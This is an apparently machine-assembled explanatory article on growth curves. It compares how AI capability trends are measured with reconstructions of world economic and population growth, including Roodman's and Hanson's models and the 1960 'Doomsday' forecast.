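# Exponential growth in AI capabilities and what the history of economic growth can tell forecasters

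## What is exponential growth, and what is being compared?

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. Savings at a fixed interest rate grow this way, and bacteria in a dish and infections in an epidemic do too for a while. Many forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) describe the progress of AI systems as exponential. They also study the world economy, which has the longest record of compounding growth that anyone has tried to measure, for hints about how long such growth lasts and whether it can speed up. Much of their disagreement comes from extending different curves and using different scales.

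### Four growth curves

A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by a constant percentage each year. In everyday speech, "exponential" often just means fast, but exponential growth can be slow. A quantity that grows by 0.03% every year takes more than two thousand years to double.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year: x(t) = x₀ + at, where x₀ is the starting value, a the yearly addition and t the number of years. Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor every year: x(t) = x₀·e^(rt), where r is the growth rate and e is a constant, about 2.718. The yearly increase gets larger as the quantity grows, but it stays the same percentage of the quantity.

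In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. The simplest formula is x(t) = C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T is a fixed date. As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks towards zero and x grows without limit, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Nothing physical reaches infinity, so a hyperbolic formula must fail at some point before T, but we can't tell from the formula when that will happen.

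A logistic curve is an S-shaped curve with the formula x(t) = K/(1 + A·e^(−kt)), where K is the ceiling, A sets how far below the ceiling the curve starts, and k sets how fast it rises. While x is small compared with K, the curve is very nearly exponential. It rises fastest when x is half of K and flattens after that.

In the table below, all four curves start at 100 and initially grow 2% a year. The hyperbolic curve has its singularity at year 50, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

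| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 110 | 111 | 111 | 110 |
| 10 | 120 | 122 | 125 | 122 |
| 20 | 140 | 149 | 167 | 148 |
| 40 | 180 | 223 | 500 | 213 |
| 49 | 198 | 266 | 5,000 | 248 |
| 100 | 300 | 739 | no value | 506 |
| 200 | 500 | 5,460 | no value | 904 |

After ten years the last three columns show 122, 125 and 122. A forecaster whose measurements are off by 3% could not tell them apart, and even the straight line is only slightly behind. The hyperbolic curve is the first to diverge noticeably. The exponential and the logistic stay within 5% of each other for forty years but eventually differ by a factor of six. A good fit to early data is therefore weak evidence for any one of these curves. To choose between them, a forecaster also needs to explain what drives the growth and what might stop it.

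### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

The doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. For exponential growth, it equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the growth rate. The rule of 70 simplifies this for mental arithmetic by dividing 70 by the yearly percentage growth. A quantity growing 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one growing 7% a year doubles in about ten. The rule is less accurate at high rates. At 30% a year it gives 2.3 years, but the exact answer with yearly compounding is 2.6.

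Growth is exponential when its doubling time is constant. In the table's exponential column, every doubling takes 35 years. In the hyperbolic column, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second twelve and a half, and the third a little over six. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the intervals add up to 50 years even if the doublings continue forever, so the formula has no finite value at year 50.

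Graphs of growth usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Taking the logarithm of the exponential formula gives log x = log x₀ + rt, the equation of a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Growth at a constant rate is therefore a straight line, while hyperbolic growth bends upwards and a logistic curve starts out straight and then levels off. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, looks at economic history this way. Output per person in the United States since 1870 follows a nearly straight line at about 2% a year, while the line for world output over the last 2,000 years gets steeper.

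Almost any smooth curve can look straight if the axes are chosen freely enough, so a straight line means little until the reader has checked both axes. One graph in the same work, by Davidson's colleague David Roodman, also transforms the horizontal axis. It spaces years by the logarithm of their distance from 2050, so that 1250, 1650, 1850, 1950 and 2000 sit at equal intervals. On those axes, accelerating hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line and steady exponential growth as a curve.

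### Money on one side, chosen scales on the other

The economic side of the comparison has an established yardstick. Gross world product is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, also gives an equivalent definition: the number of people in the world multiplied by their average income. World product can double because there are twice as many people, because each is twice as rich, or through some mixture of the two. A sum of money has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one economy twice the size of another, once prices are adjusted for inflation. The yardstick still embodies a point of view. The economist Anton Korinek, who reviewed Davidson's work, opened with the question "growth in what?" (Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, points out that economists defined such measures from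 an explicitly human-centred perspective.)

AI capability has no natural unit, so researchers have to choose one. One choice is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, researchers time people on a set of tasks, fit a curve for each AI model relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and find where the curve crosses 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, the research organisation that devised the measure, reported "a fairly robust exponential trend".

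Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, publishes a different scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one number per model. The formula is performance = σ(α[C − D]), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones, and σ is a logistic curve running from 0 to 1. Epoch AI fits C, D and α to all the recorded scores together. It chose the numbering arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The best models' scores have risen in a straight line since September 2024, at a rate Epoch AI estimates to be 14 points a year.

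So the same progress appears as an exponential on one measure and a straight line on the other. When the index came out, Epoch AI noted that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. If that relation held exactly, an index rising by 14 points a year would mean 2.8 doublings a year, and the time horizon would grow as h = h₀·2^(2.8t), about sevenfold every year.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay by a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, makes this point at length and gives a reason for the match. METR's fit uses nearly the same formula as Epoch's, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of capability. Steady gains on the test therefore appear as exponential growth in the time horizon.

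It is unclear whether either scale measures capability itself. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. The essay's best argument against treating the horizon as a measure of capability is that, if the two were proportional, that one release would have added more capability than the whole history of computing before it. The essay suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, in which case part of the exponential growth in the horizon comes from how much longer people take on harder tasks. This is plausible, but a defender of the time horizon can answer that the cost of work depends on how long it takes, and that people intuitively underestimate large differences.

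The index is not an absolute measure either. Epoch AI treats it as linear, so that in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but warns that other things people care about need not be linear in it. Even this linearity comes from assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, stretched or shifted. Percentage growth on the index is meaningless because its zero point is arbitrary. A rise from 130 to 150 is 15%, but if Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, the same progress would be a rise from 30 to 50, or 67%.

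Changing the scale used to measure AI capability affects growth rates more than forecasts of dates. Extending a straight line to some index score gives the same date as extending an exponential to the matching task length, as long as the relation between the two scales holds. But nobody can compare a growth rate of "AI capability" with the world economy's 3% growth rate to say how many times faster AI is improving, because the ratio depends on the scale.

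### Transformative AI and explosive growth

One way around this difficulty is to judge AI by its effect on a quantity that already has a unit. Researchers at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) did this in stages. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that definition leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed one. AI would qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that causes such a change. It would also qualify if it could do, at about human cost, the tasks behind most full-time jobs of 2016 or behind more than half of the world's wages. Surveillance or weapons technology built on AI could also count if it became the main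 cause of the transition.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser writes that readers kept taking the term "transformative AI" too lightly. He blames popular talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars.

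Ajeya Cotra, who was forecasting for the same organisation when transformative AI would arrive, defined it in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy would then double in two and a half years instead of twenty-five. She based the factor of ten on the growth rates before and after the Industrial Revolution, roughly 0.1% and 1% a year, as she explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Her definition assumes that people use the software wherever it is profitable, so it describes what the technology could do for growth.

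Cotra chose growth mainly because it captures the size of the impact and leaves everything else open. The impact could come from one general program or many specialised ones, and nobody has to settle whether the software has feelings. The usual alternative, artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can do everything a human can, invites those disputes. It is also vague about which human the software has to match. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* lists three possible standards: beating everyone, the top tenth or the median person. Cotra conceded that a definition based on effects doesn't describe the machine, so she based her forecast on something more concrete, the cost of the computation needed to train a single model that would have those effects.

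Cotra had put the probability of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80%, which is high for such an extraordinary event. Defining transformative AI by a growth rate also let Davidson check that estimate against economists' growth forecasts. Davidson reasoned that if economics gave strong reasons to expect 3% growth until 2100, it would rule out transformative AI by then.

He therefore examined what he called explosive growth, in which gross world product grows by 30% a year. At that rate, the world economy would double every two to three years, and one year would bring as much change as a decade does now. Davidson illustrates the pace with mobile phones, which were a $10,000 novelty in 1983. By 2021, 3.5 billion people had smartphones. At ten times the speed, that change would have taken four years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) tightens the definition by requiring gross world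 product to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes a fast rebound after a collapse, which would otherwise qualify even though it left the world no richer than before the collapse.

Cotra's threshold, which requires output to grow ten times faster, is narrower than Karnofsky's original definition. AI-based weapons or surveillance could meet his definition by transforming the world without speeding up growth that much. Crossing the threshold would not necessarily be good, and Davidson notes that the value of explosive growth would depend on its effects on people and the planet.

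### Two records, two forecasts

Past growth rates support two different forecasts. For about a century and a half, output per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady 2% or so a year. If that trend continues, there will be no explosive growth by 2100. But total world output over the past ten thousand years, for which the data are far less certain, has grown at an accelerating rate. Davidson notes that the rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If that pattern continues, growth will reach 30% a year in a few decades. On these two trends alone, he would give some weight to each, relying on the recent and better data for the near future and increasingly on the long acceleration for more distant dates.

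## Has the world economy grown exponentially, or faster than that?

Since about 1950 the world economy has grown roughly exponentially, at 3% to 5% a year. Everyone in this debate accepts that growth sped up before then, but they disagree about whether it did so smoothly over ten thousand years, in jumps between long steady periods, or in one step during the nineteenth century. Each account leads to a different forecast, and most of the evidence that could show which is right comes from centuries when nobody measured output.

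### How economists reconstruct early world product

Every figure for world product before 1800 is an estimated population multiplied by an estimated average income. Most of the figures in use derive from the work of the economist Angus Maddison, who published totals for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and various later dates. According to *The World Economy* (Maddison, 2001), population had risen 22-fold since the year 1000 and income per person 13-fold, making world product nearly 300 times larger.

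In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present*, De Long (1998) extended the series much further back. He took population figures from earlier authors and estimated incomes using a theory that goes back to Thomas Malthus. When the food supply limits a population, extra income lets more children survive, and the population grows until income falls back to subsistence. Fast population growth therefore suggests that income is somewhat above subsistence. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, and De Long applied that relation to earlier periods.

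Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, doubts that De Long's method works, because the relation it uses comes from the period when the world was leaving Malthusian conditions behind. The method's results also matched poorly with estimates that Maddison published later. Between the years 1 and 1000, average income rises from $404 to $494 by De Long's method but falls from $467 to $453 in Maddison's estimates. When De Long reposted the paper as Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), he wrote that his thinking had changed on a number of the issues.

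Roodman therefore built his own series. He took Maddison's incomes where they exist, assumed $400 a year (in 1990 dollars) for everyone alive in or before 10,000 BC, and interpolated between those points. His totals give these growth rates:

| Period | World product, billions of 1990 dollars | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 1.6 to 78 | 0.04% | 1,800 years |
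| 1 to 1000 | 78 to 120 | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000 to 1500 | 120 to 274 | 0.17% | 420 years |
| 1500 to 1820 | 274 to 741 | 0.31% | 220 years |
| 1820 to 1913 | 741 to 2,767 | 1.4% | 49 years |
| 1913 to 1950 | 2,767 to 5,318 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950 to 1970 | 5,318 to 13,751 | 4.9% | 15 years |
| 1970 to 2019 | 13,751 to 73,640 | 3.5% | 20 years |

The top rows are much less reliable than the bottom ones. Published population estimates for the distant past rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is not independent confirmation because, according to Roodman, authors largely copied and adjusted one another's numbers. Many of them rely on an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) points out that even Maddison drew heavily on the atlas for all dates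 before 1500.

A database that climate modellers use gives population estimates with an uncertainty of plus or minus 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. An error that large could account for the early acceleration in Roodman's series, where growth is 0.04% a year before the year 1 and twice that over the next fifteen centuries. If 75% more people were alive in the year 1 than the series assumes, at the same income per person, growth would have been 0.045% a year before that date and 0.046% afterwards.

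The income estimates are no more reliable. Roodman's interpolation makes income move with population, so his series shows average income falling slightly in the fourteenth century, when the Black Death is thought to have made the surviving Europeans richer. *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), a post by an ancient historian on the blog Book and Sword, argues more broadly that there is a good deal of historical evidence against De Long's assumptions about the premodern world, and that economists seldom consult this evidence.

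### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University, and he revised the paper in 2000. His first model simply adds exponentials together:

y(t) = c₁·2^(t/D₁) + c₂·2^(t/D₂) + …

Here y is world product, each D is the doubling time of one growth mode, and each c sets how large that mode is at time zero. A fast mode can remain a tiny part of the economy for a long time, but once it becomes the largest term, the whole economy grows at nearly its rate. Farming populations, for example, seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before farming dominated the world economy. Hanson tentatively suggests that organised science played the same part before industry. The number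 of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took around a century to double.

Four terms fit the data well, but one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, corresponds to nothing obvious in history. It seems to be there only to smooth the passage from farming to industry. Hanson's second model removes it by combining modes with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

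C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

In this formula, x and y are the old and new modes and a is the substitution parameter. When a = 1, C is the sum of x and y. The growth rate of C is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a, so the larger a is, the more abruptly the economy switches to the new mode. Hanson estimates that a was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which makes sense if both competed for the same land and labour, but only 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. At that value, industry's weight in the average takes more than four centuries to rise from a tenth to nine tenths.

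The table gives Hanson's results for both models. Its first row covers the growth of the largest animal brains since the Cambrian explosion, which he includes as the process that had to come before the human economy.

| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Dominant from | Doubling time, CES | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
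| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The average error is 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES version. The best-fitting hyperbola misses by 10% on average and reaches infinity in 2004. This comparison favours Hanson's models less than it seems to, because each extra mode adds adjustable numbers that a simple hyperbola lacks, and an error of under 2% means little when the data may be wrong by half or more. Hanson used De Long's series but replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones. Roodman found that one replacement, half a million people around 750,000 BC, probably contains an error, since the density and area in its source multiply to nearly ten million.

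Hanson then asks what a further mode would look like. In the CES version, the doubling time shrank about 150-fold from brains to hunting, 250-fold from hunting to farming and 140-fold from farming to industry. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In one of his illustrations, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

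The timing of the next growth mode is much less certain. If the industrial mode lasts for as many of its own doubling times as hunting or farming did, the next mode should arrive around 2067 or 2075. If the industrial mode instead ends once world product has grown by the same factor as it did during hunting or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996.

The estimate of weeks is less secure than the three similar ratios suggest. One ratio comes from brain sizes, and the plain-sum model, which fits almost as well, gives anything from under three weeks to four years. Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900. The plain sum then forecast 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, against an actual 37-fold, while the CES version, which he prefers, forecast 22-fold. More recent growth also counts against the CES version. With the two modes at equal weight in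 2020, it implies annual growth of about 5.5% and rising. Actual growth in the 2010s was around 3.5%, or a little over 4% with the allowance De Long's series makes for better and more varied products.

### More people, more ideas

Hanson's curves describe accelerations without explaining why growth should speed up. The usual explanation starts from a peculiarity of ideas, which is that any number of people can use the same one at once. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this with Malthus. Suppose each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful. A population twice as large then has twice as many inventions, and since everyone can use them all, technology improves at twice the percentage rate:

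growth rate of technology = g·P

where P is population and g is inventiveness per person. Under Malthusian conditions better technology leads to more people at the same income. If output is A·P^α, with A for technology, land fixed and α below 1, then holding output per person constant makes population grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. Hence:

growth rate of population = g·P/(1 − α)

The growth rate is proportional to population, which produces the hyperbolic curve described in the previous section. Kremer found this pattern in population estimates going back a million years. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those with larger starting populations had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison is useful because it does not require estimates of world growth rates in the distant past, although it still depends on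 estimates of early populations.

The feedback has since weakened because extra output no longer leads to extra people. The average number of births per woman fell from almost five in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s. There are still increasing returns, meaning that doubling all inputs, including ideas, more than doubles output. But with population growth slowing, the extra inventors would have to come from something other than births.

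### Roodman's date for infinity

Roodman wrote his paper in 2020 for Open Philanthropy and posted it as a preprint in May 2026. He applies the same logic to world product and lets the data decide how strongly growth depends on size:

growth rate = s·y^B

In this equation, y is world product and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, as in Kremer's model. Roodman's estimate is B = 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.5.

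Any B above 0 sends output to infinity at a finite date, and a short calculation gives the date. The equation means that dy/dt = s·y^(1+B). Now follow y^(−B), a quantity that shrinks as output grows and is zero when output is infinite. Its rate of change is −B·y^(−B−1)·dy/dt, which simplifies to −sB. It therefore falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero after y^(−B)/(sB) years. Because s·y^B is the current growth rate, this becomes:

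time to infinity = 1/(B × current growth rate)

At 3% growth and B = 0.55, output would become infinite in 1/0.0165, or about 61 years. Explosive growth of 30% a year would arrive about six years before that, with output 66 times today's.

Roodman's own date for infinite output is much earlier. His full model adds depreciation and random shocks with lasting effects. For instance, an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, and all later growth with it. He fitted the model to 35 observations from 10,000 BC to 2019, then simulated later growth. Output becomes infinite in 2047 in the median simulation. In the model, the probability that this never happens is about one in 10⁶⁹.

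The gap between 28 and 61 years comes from the growth rate. For the world product of 2019, Roodman's fitted equation gives growth of about 7% a year, twice the rate his series shows for the 2010s. At 7%, the formula gives 25 years, and the random shocks add about three more. The early date therefore depends on growth jumping at once to a rate that, according to the curve, the economy should already have reached but had not.

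The paper's own checks show the same problem. Roodman compared each observation with the range the model predicts from the previous observation. The observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913 are increasingly high in their ranges, and those from 1960 onwards are increasingly low. For six decades, growth has accelerated less than the model predicts, so the shortfall is hard to attribute to random shocks.

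Errors in the early data have surprisingly little effect on the date when the model projects infinite output. Scaling the oldest output figures up or down by a factor of almost three, and later ones by less, moves the median only to 2043 or 2050. Fitting the model to different periods, with yearly or ten-yearly figures after 1950, gives dates from 2041 to 2073. The choice of quantity matters more, since the same model fitted to population alone reaches infinity in 2175.

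Roodman treats the infinite output as a sign that the equation leaves out something that will start to matter, such as natural resources, rather than as a forecast. When he adds a resource that production uses up to a simulated economy, output shoots upward and then collapses to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He also argues that steady growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth. If population, capital and technology all depend on output, accelerating growth follows easily, whereas economists get constant growth from their standard models only by assuming that some input grows at a constant rate. Population is the most plausible such input, but its growth rate in the United States fell fourfold between the 1820s and the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7% a year. This is a puzzle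 for growth theory, but only a weak reason to expect steady growth to end.

### A long acceleration or a single step?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined population estimates and several archaeological datasets and found very little support for the claim behind Kremer's model. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but sees almost nothing to show that this continued an older trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a widely read blog post, imagines an ancient Egyptian economist plotting growth and correctly extending the line to the early twenty-first century. Garfinkel's findings undermine this popular version of the argument, because the Egyptian's data would have been largely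 guesswork.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defended the view that growth has accelerated over the long run in the discussion below Garfinkel's post. He agrees that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but argues that discarding them removes only one piece of the evidence. Growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the data are better, and a few exponentials fit that period terribly. He adds that a model with three growth rates and two dates when growth jumps has more freedom to fit any data. This last argument is weaker than it sounds because, as another participant replied, knowledge of how farming and industry spread could easily outweigh a preference for fewer parameters.

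In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman objects that Garfinkel tests too narrow a claim, namely that growth rises in exact proportion to output (B = 1), when any B above 0 leads to infinity. Roodman concedes that growth may have accelerated in episodes. His model, fitted only to data up to 1700, gives a probability of about 10% that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. But he points out that episodic growth need not mean slower change in the future, because if Hanson's growth modes continued beyond the next one, they would follow each other within days.

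The economist Benjamin Jones takes seriously the idea that growth rose in a single step, and draws a more cautious lesson from it. His review of Davidson's report, *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, uses an argument that doesn't require ancient statistics. People below a certain income starve, so modern growth cannot have gone on for long before the nineteenth century. By Maddison's figures, average world income in 1870 was $884, and running 1.7% annual growth backwards from there reaches the subsistence level of $400 by about 1823.

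Jones then argues against inferring a future tenfold rise in the growth rate from a past one. If early growth was 0.3% a year, today's 3% is ten times as fast. If it was 0.03%, the factor is a hundred, and if it was zero, the factor is infinite. In all three cases, though, growth rose by about three percentage points. There is therefore precedent for a rise of three points, but not for the 27 points that another tenfold rise, from 3% to 30%, would require.

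Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth. He also proposed counting only growth rates that lasted through several doublings, which rules out arbitrarily low starting points. The 1600 example shows that a past rise in percentage points doesn't set an upper limit on future growth. But Jones is right that the factor of ten is no more reliable than the early data, which are uncertain enough to change it severalfold.

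### Growth by addition

Newer research questions whether even modern growth is exponential. It concerns total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, which economists use as a rough measure of technology. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that it grows by a constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage as textbooks assume. With US productivity set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 a year. That was a growth rate of 2.45% at first and half that forty years later, when productivity had doubled.

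Both curves fit past data well, so Philippon fitted each to the years 1947 to 1983 and tested its predictions through 2019. The straight line came close, while the exponential ended far too high. Across 23 countries since 1890, the exponential's ten-year forecasts had errors 30% to 60% larger than the straight line's. On this account, the productivity slowdown in the United States is an illusion that comes from expecting growth at a constant percentage.

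Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, repeated the test with Bayesian statistics, in which each model gains or loses probability according to how well it forecasts. They initially gave the exponential model a 90% probability. The probabilities barely changed until the 1970s, but by 2022 almost all the probability had shifted to the additive model, in which growth follows a straight line. The result was the same for most other countries, including Taiwan during its economic "miracle", though the evidence for China is ambiguous. Jones et al. claim only that a straight line is a useful approximation. They can rule out a curve that bends upwards as strongly as an exponential, but not one that bends less.

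If productivity grows by a constant amount b each year, its growth rate is b/A, where A is the level of productivity. This is Roodman's equation with B = −1, in which percentage growth slows as the level rises. It doesn't directly contradict his estimate of 0.55, which covers total output over twelve thousand years, including the growth of population and capital. A more productive economy also accumulates more capital, so output per worker rises faster than productivity. Output per worker goes up by a larger amount each year, even as its percentage growth declines towards zero.

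Over the longer run, Philippon finds breaks at which the yearly additions suddenly increased. They occur around 1650 and 1830 in Britain, which he uses for the period before 1890, and around 1930 in the United States, after the spread of electricity. The American break more than tripled the yearly addition. His series therefore curves upwards over the centuries because of a few technological revolutions, and is nearly straight between them. This fits the step-change reading better than the hyperbola, but with several steps instead of one, and with declining percentage growth after each.

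### What each reading gives a forecaster

A forecaster who starts from history has to decide which past pattern will continue. The table shows what each choice implies if world product is now growing at about 3% a year.

| What stays regular | Starting point for a forecast |
|---|---|
| Percentage growth, as since 1950 | 3% a year, with output nine times today's by 2100 |
| The speed-up from one mode to the next (Hanson) | Steady growth until a jump of uncertain date, then doublings in weeks |
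| The link between size and growth rate (Roodman) | 30% a year after 55 years, infinity after 61 |
| The past rise in percentage points (Benjamin Jones) | 3% a year, or about 6% after another step like the last |
| Yearly additions to productivity (Philippon) | Slowly falling percentage growth until the next break |

Whether growth looks exponential or faster depends largely on the period. Growth has slowed a little over the last fifty years but accelerated strongly over the last five hundred. It has also accelerated over the last ten thousand, but the data are too poor to reveal the shape of that acceleration. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that extending the long-run trend implies massive increases in the growth rate this century, but that the last half-century has lagged far behind that trend. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky still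 judges acceleration a reasonable, though ambiguous, fit to the record.

Davidson is right to prefer the recent data for forecasting the next decade or two, because a hyperbola that has overpredicted growth since 1960 is a poor basis for predicting a date. Even over that short a period, it matters whether growth is exponential or additive. Assuming a constant population, Philippon forecasts that US output will double between 2020 and 2060 if growth is exponential, and rise by 59% if it is additive.

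In the longer term, the historical record is a reason to take another acceleration seriously, whether AI or something else causes it. Philippon puts the chance of a new break at 0.5% to 1% a year, or 31% to 52% by 2100. A break as large as the one in the 1930s would raise American productivity growth from about 0.7% a year to a little over 3%, and growth in output per worker to just under 5%, so a new break need not be explosive. To forecast growth of 30% a year, a forecaster has to rely on either Hanson's ratios, which are based on three transitions, or Roodman's curve, which growth has been falling below for sixty years.

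## What do populations, epidemics and computer chips teach about extending a growth curve?

People who extend an AI trend cite world output as a precedent, but they also cite human population, the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, and computer chips. The growth had a different cause in each case, and the cause determined how long the growth lasted.

### Population and the date of infinity

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a forecast that human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the equation dN/dt = aN, in which N is the population and a its growth rate. Biologists usually assume that a falls as a population gets more crowded, which produces a logistic curve. Such curves fit fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University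 of Illinois, and his co-authors argued that people are different because they communicate. They can form coalitions against the hazards of nature, and a larger coalition may be more effective. The authors therefore let the growth rate rise with population:

a = a₀·N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants. The solution is a hyperbola, N = K/(T − t)^k, where K is another constant and T is the date at which N becomes infinite.

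The authors fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. They found k = 0.990, K = 179 billion and T = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Because k is close to 1, the growth rate is almost proportional to population, as in Kremer's later model. Roodman's model of world product uses the same equation with output in place of population.

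The fraction 0.87 puts the date in mid-November, but the margin of error runs from 2021 to 2032. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the exact day was a joke.

Even the margin of 5.5 years is misleading, because it measures how precisely the data fix the date if the equation keeps holding, not how likely the equation is to hold. The authors calculated that Charlemagne could have used their formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own accuracy at about ten years. By their calculation, the forecast would have grown more precise for over a thousand years, but population growth began to slow within a decade of the paper's publication.

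The table compares the formula's results with United Nations population estimates, both for the middle of the year.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

*Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) reports that in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, the population was still slightly ahead of the formula's schedule. But the growth rate had fallen below the formula's long before. The formula requires growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 2.7% in 1990. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) points out that actual growth peaked at about 2% in the 1960s. The formula's totals stayed roughly right for a quarter of a century after growth had stopped accelerating, so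 a forecaster who watched the doubling time would have noticed the change much earlier than one who watched the total.

Population stopped following the curve because people had fewer children. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about too few births. Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing smaller families. This is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which ends by calling for smaller families. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family. Birth rates have since fallen by about that much, and in most countries this happened without the legislation or heavy taxes that the paper mentions as possible methods.

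It is hard to tell how seriously the authors took their forecast. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026), a historian's account based on von Foerster's papers, reports that von Foerster, a trained magician, defended the article in earnest replies to critics and never wrote about human population again. He wrote a withering answer to one letter in *Science*, then hurriedly revised it when he learned that the letter was a joke. But Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, remembers it as tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026). By his account, von Foerster wanted people to limit population growth themselves before finite resources did it for them.

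MacEachern also found a letter that a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, sent to von Foerster that same November. She wrote that if women could have only the children they wished for, "our problem of over population would soon be regulated". She had identified why population growth would stop following the curve, a cause that did not show up in two thousand years of population totals.

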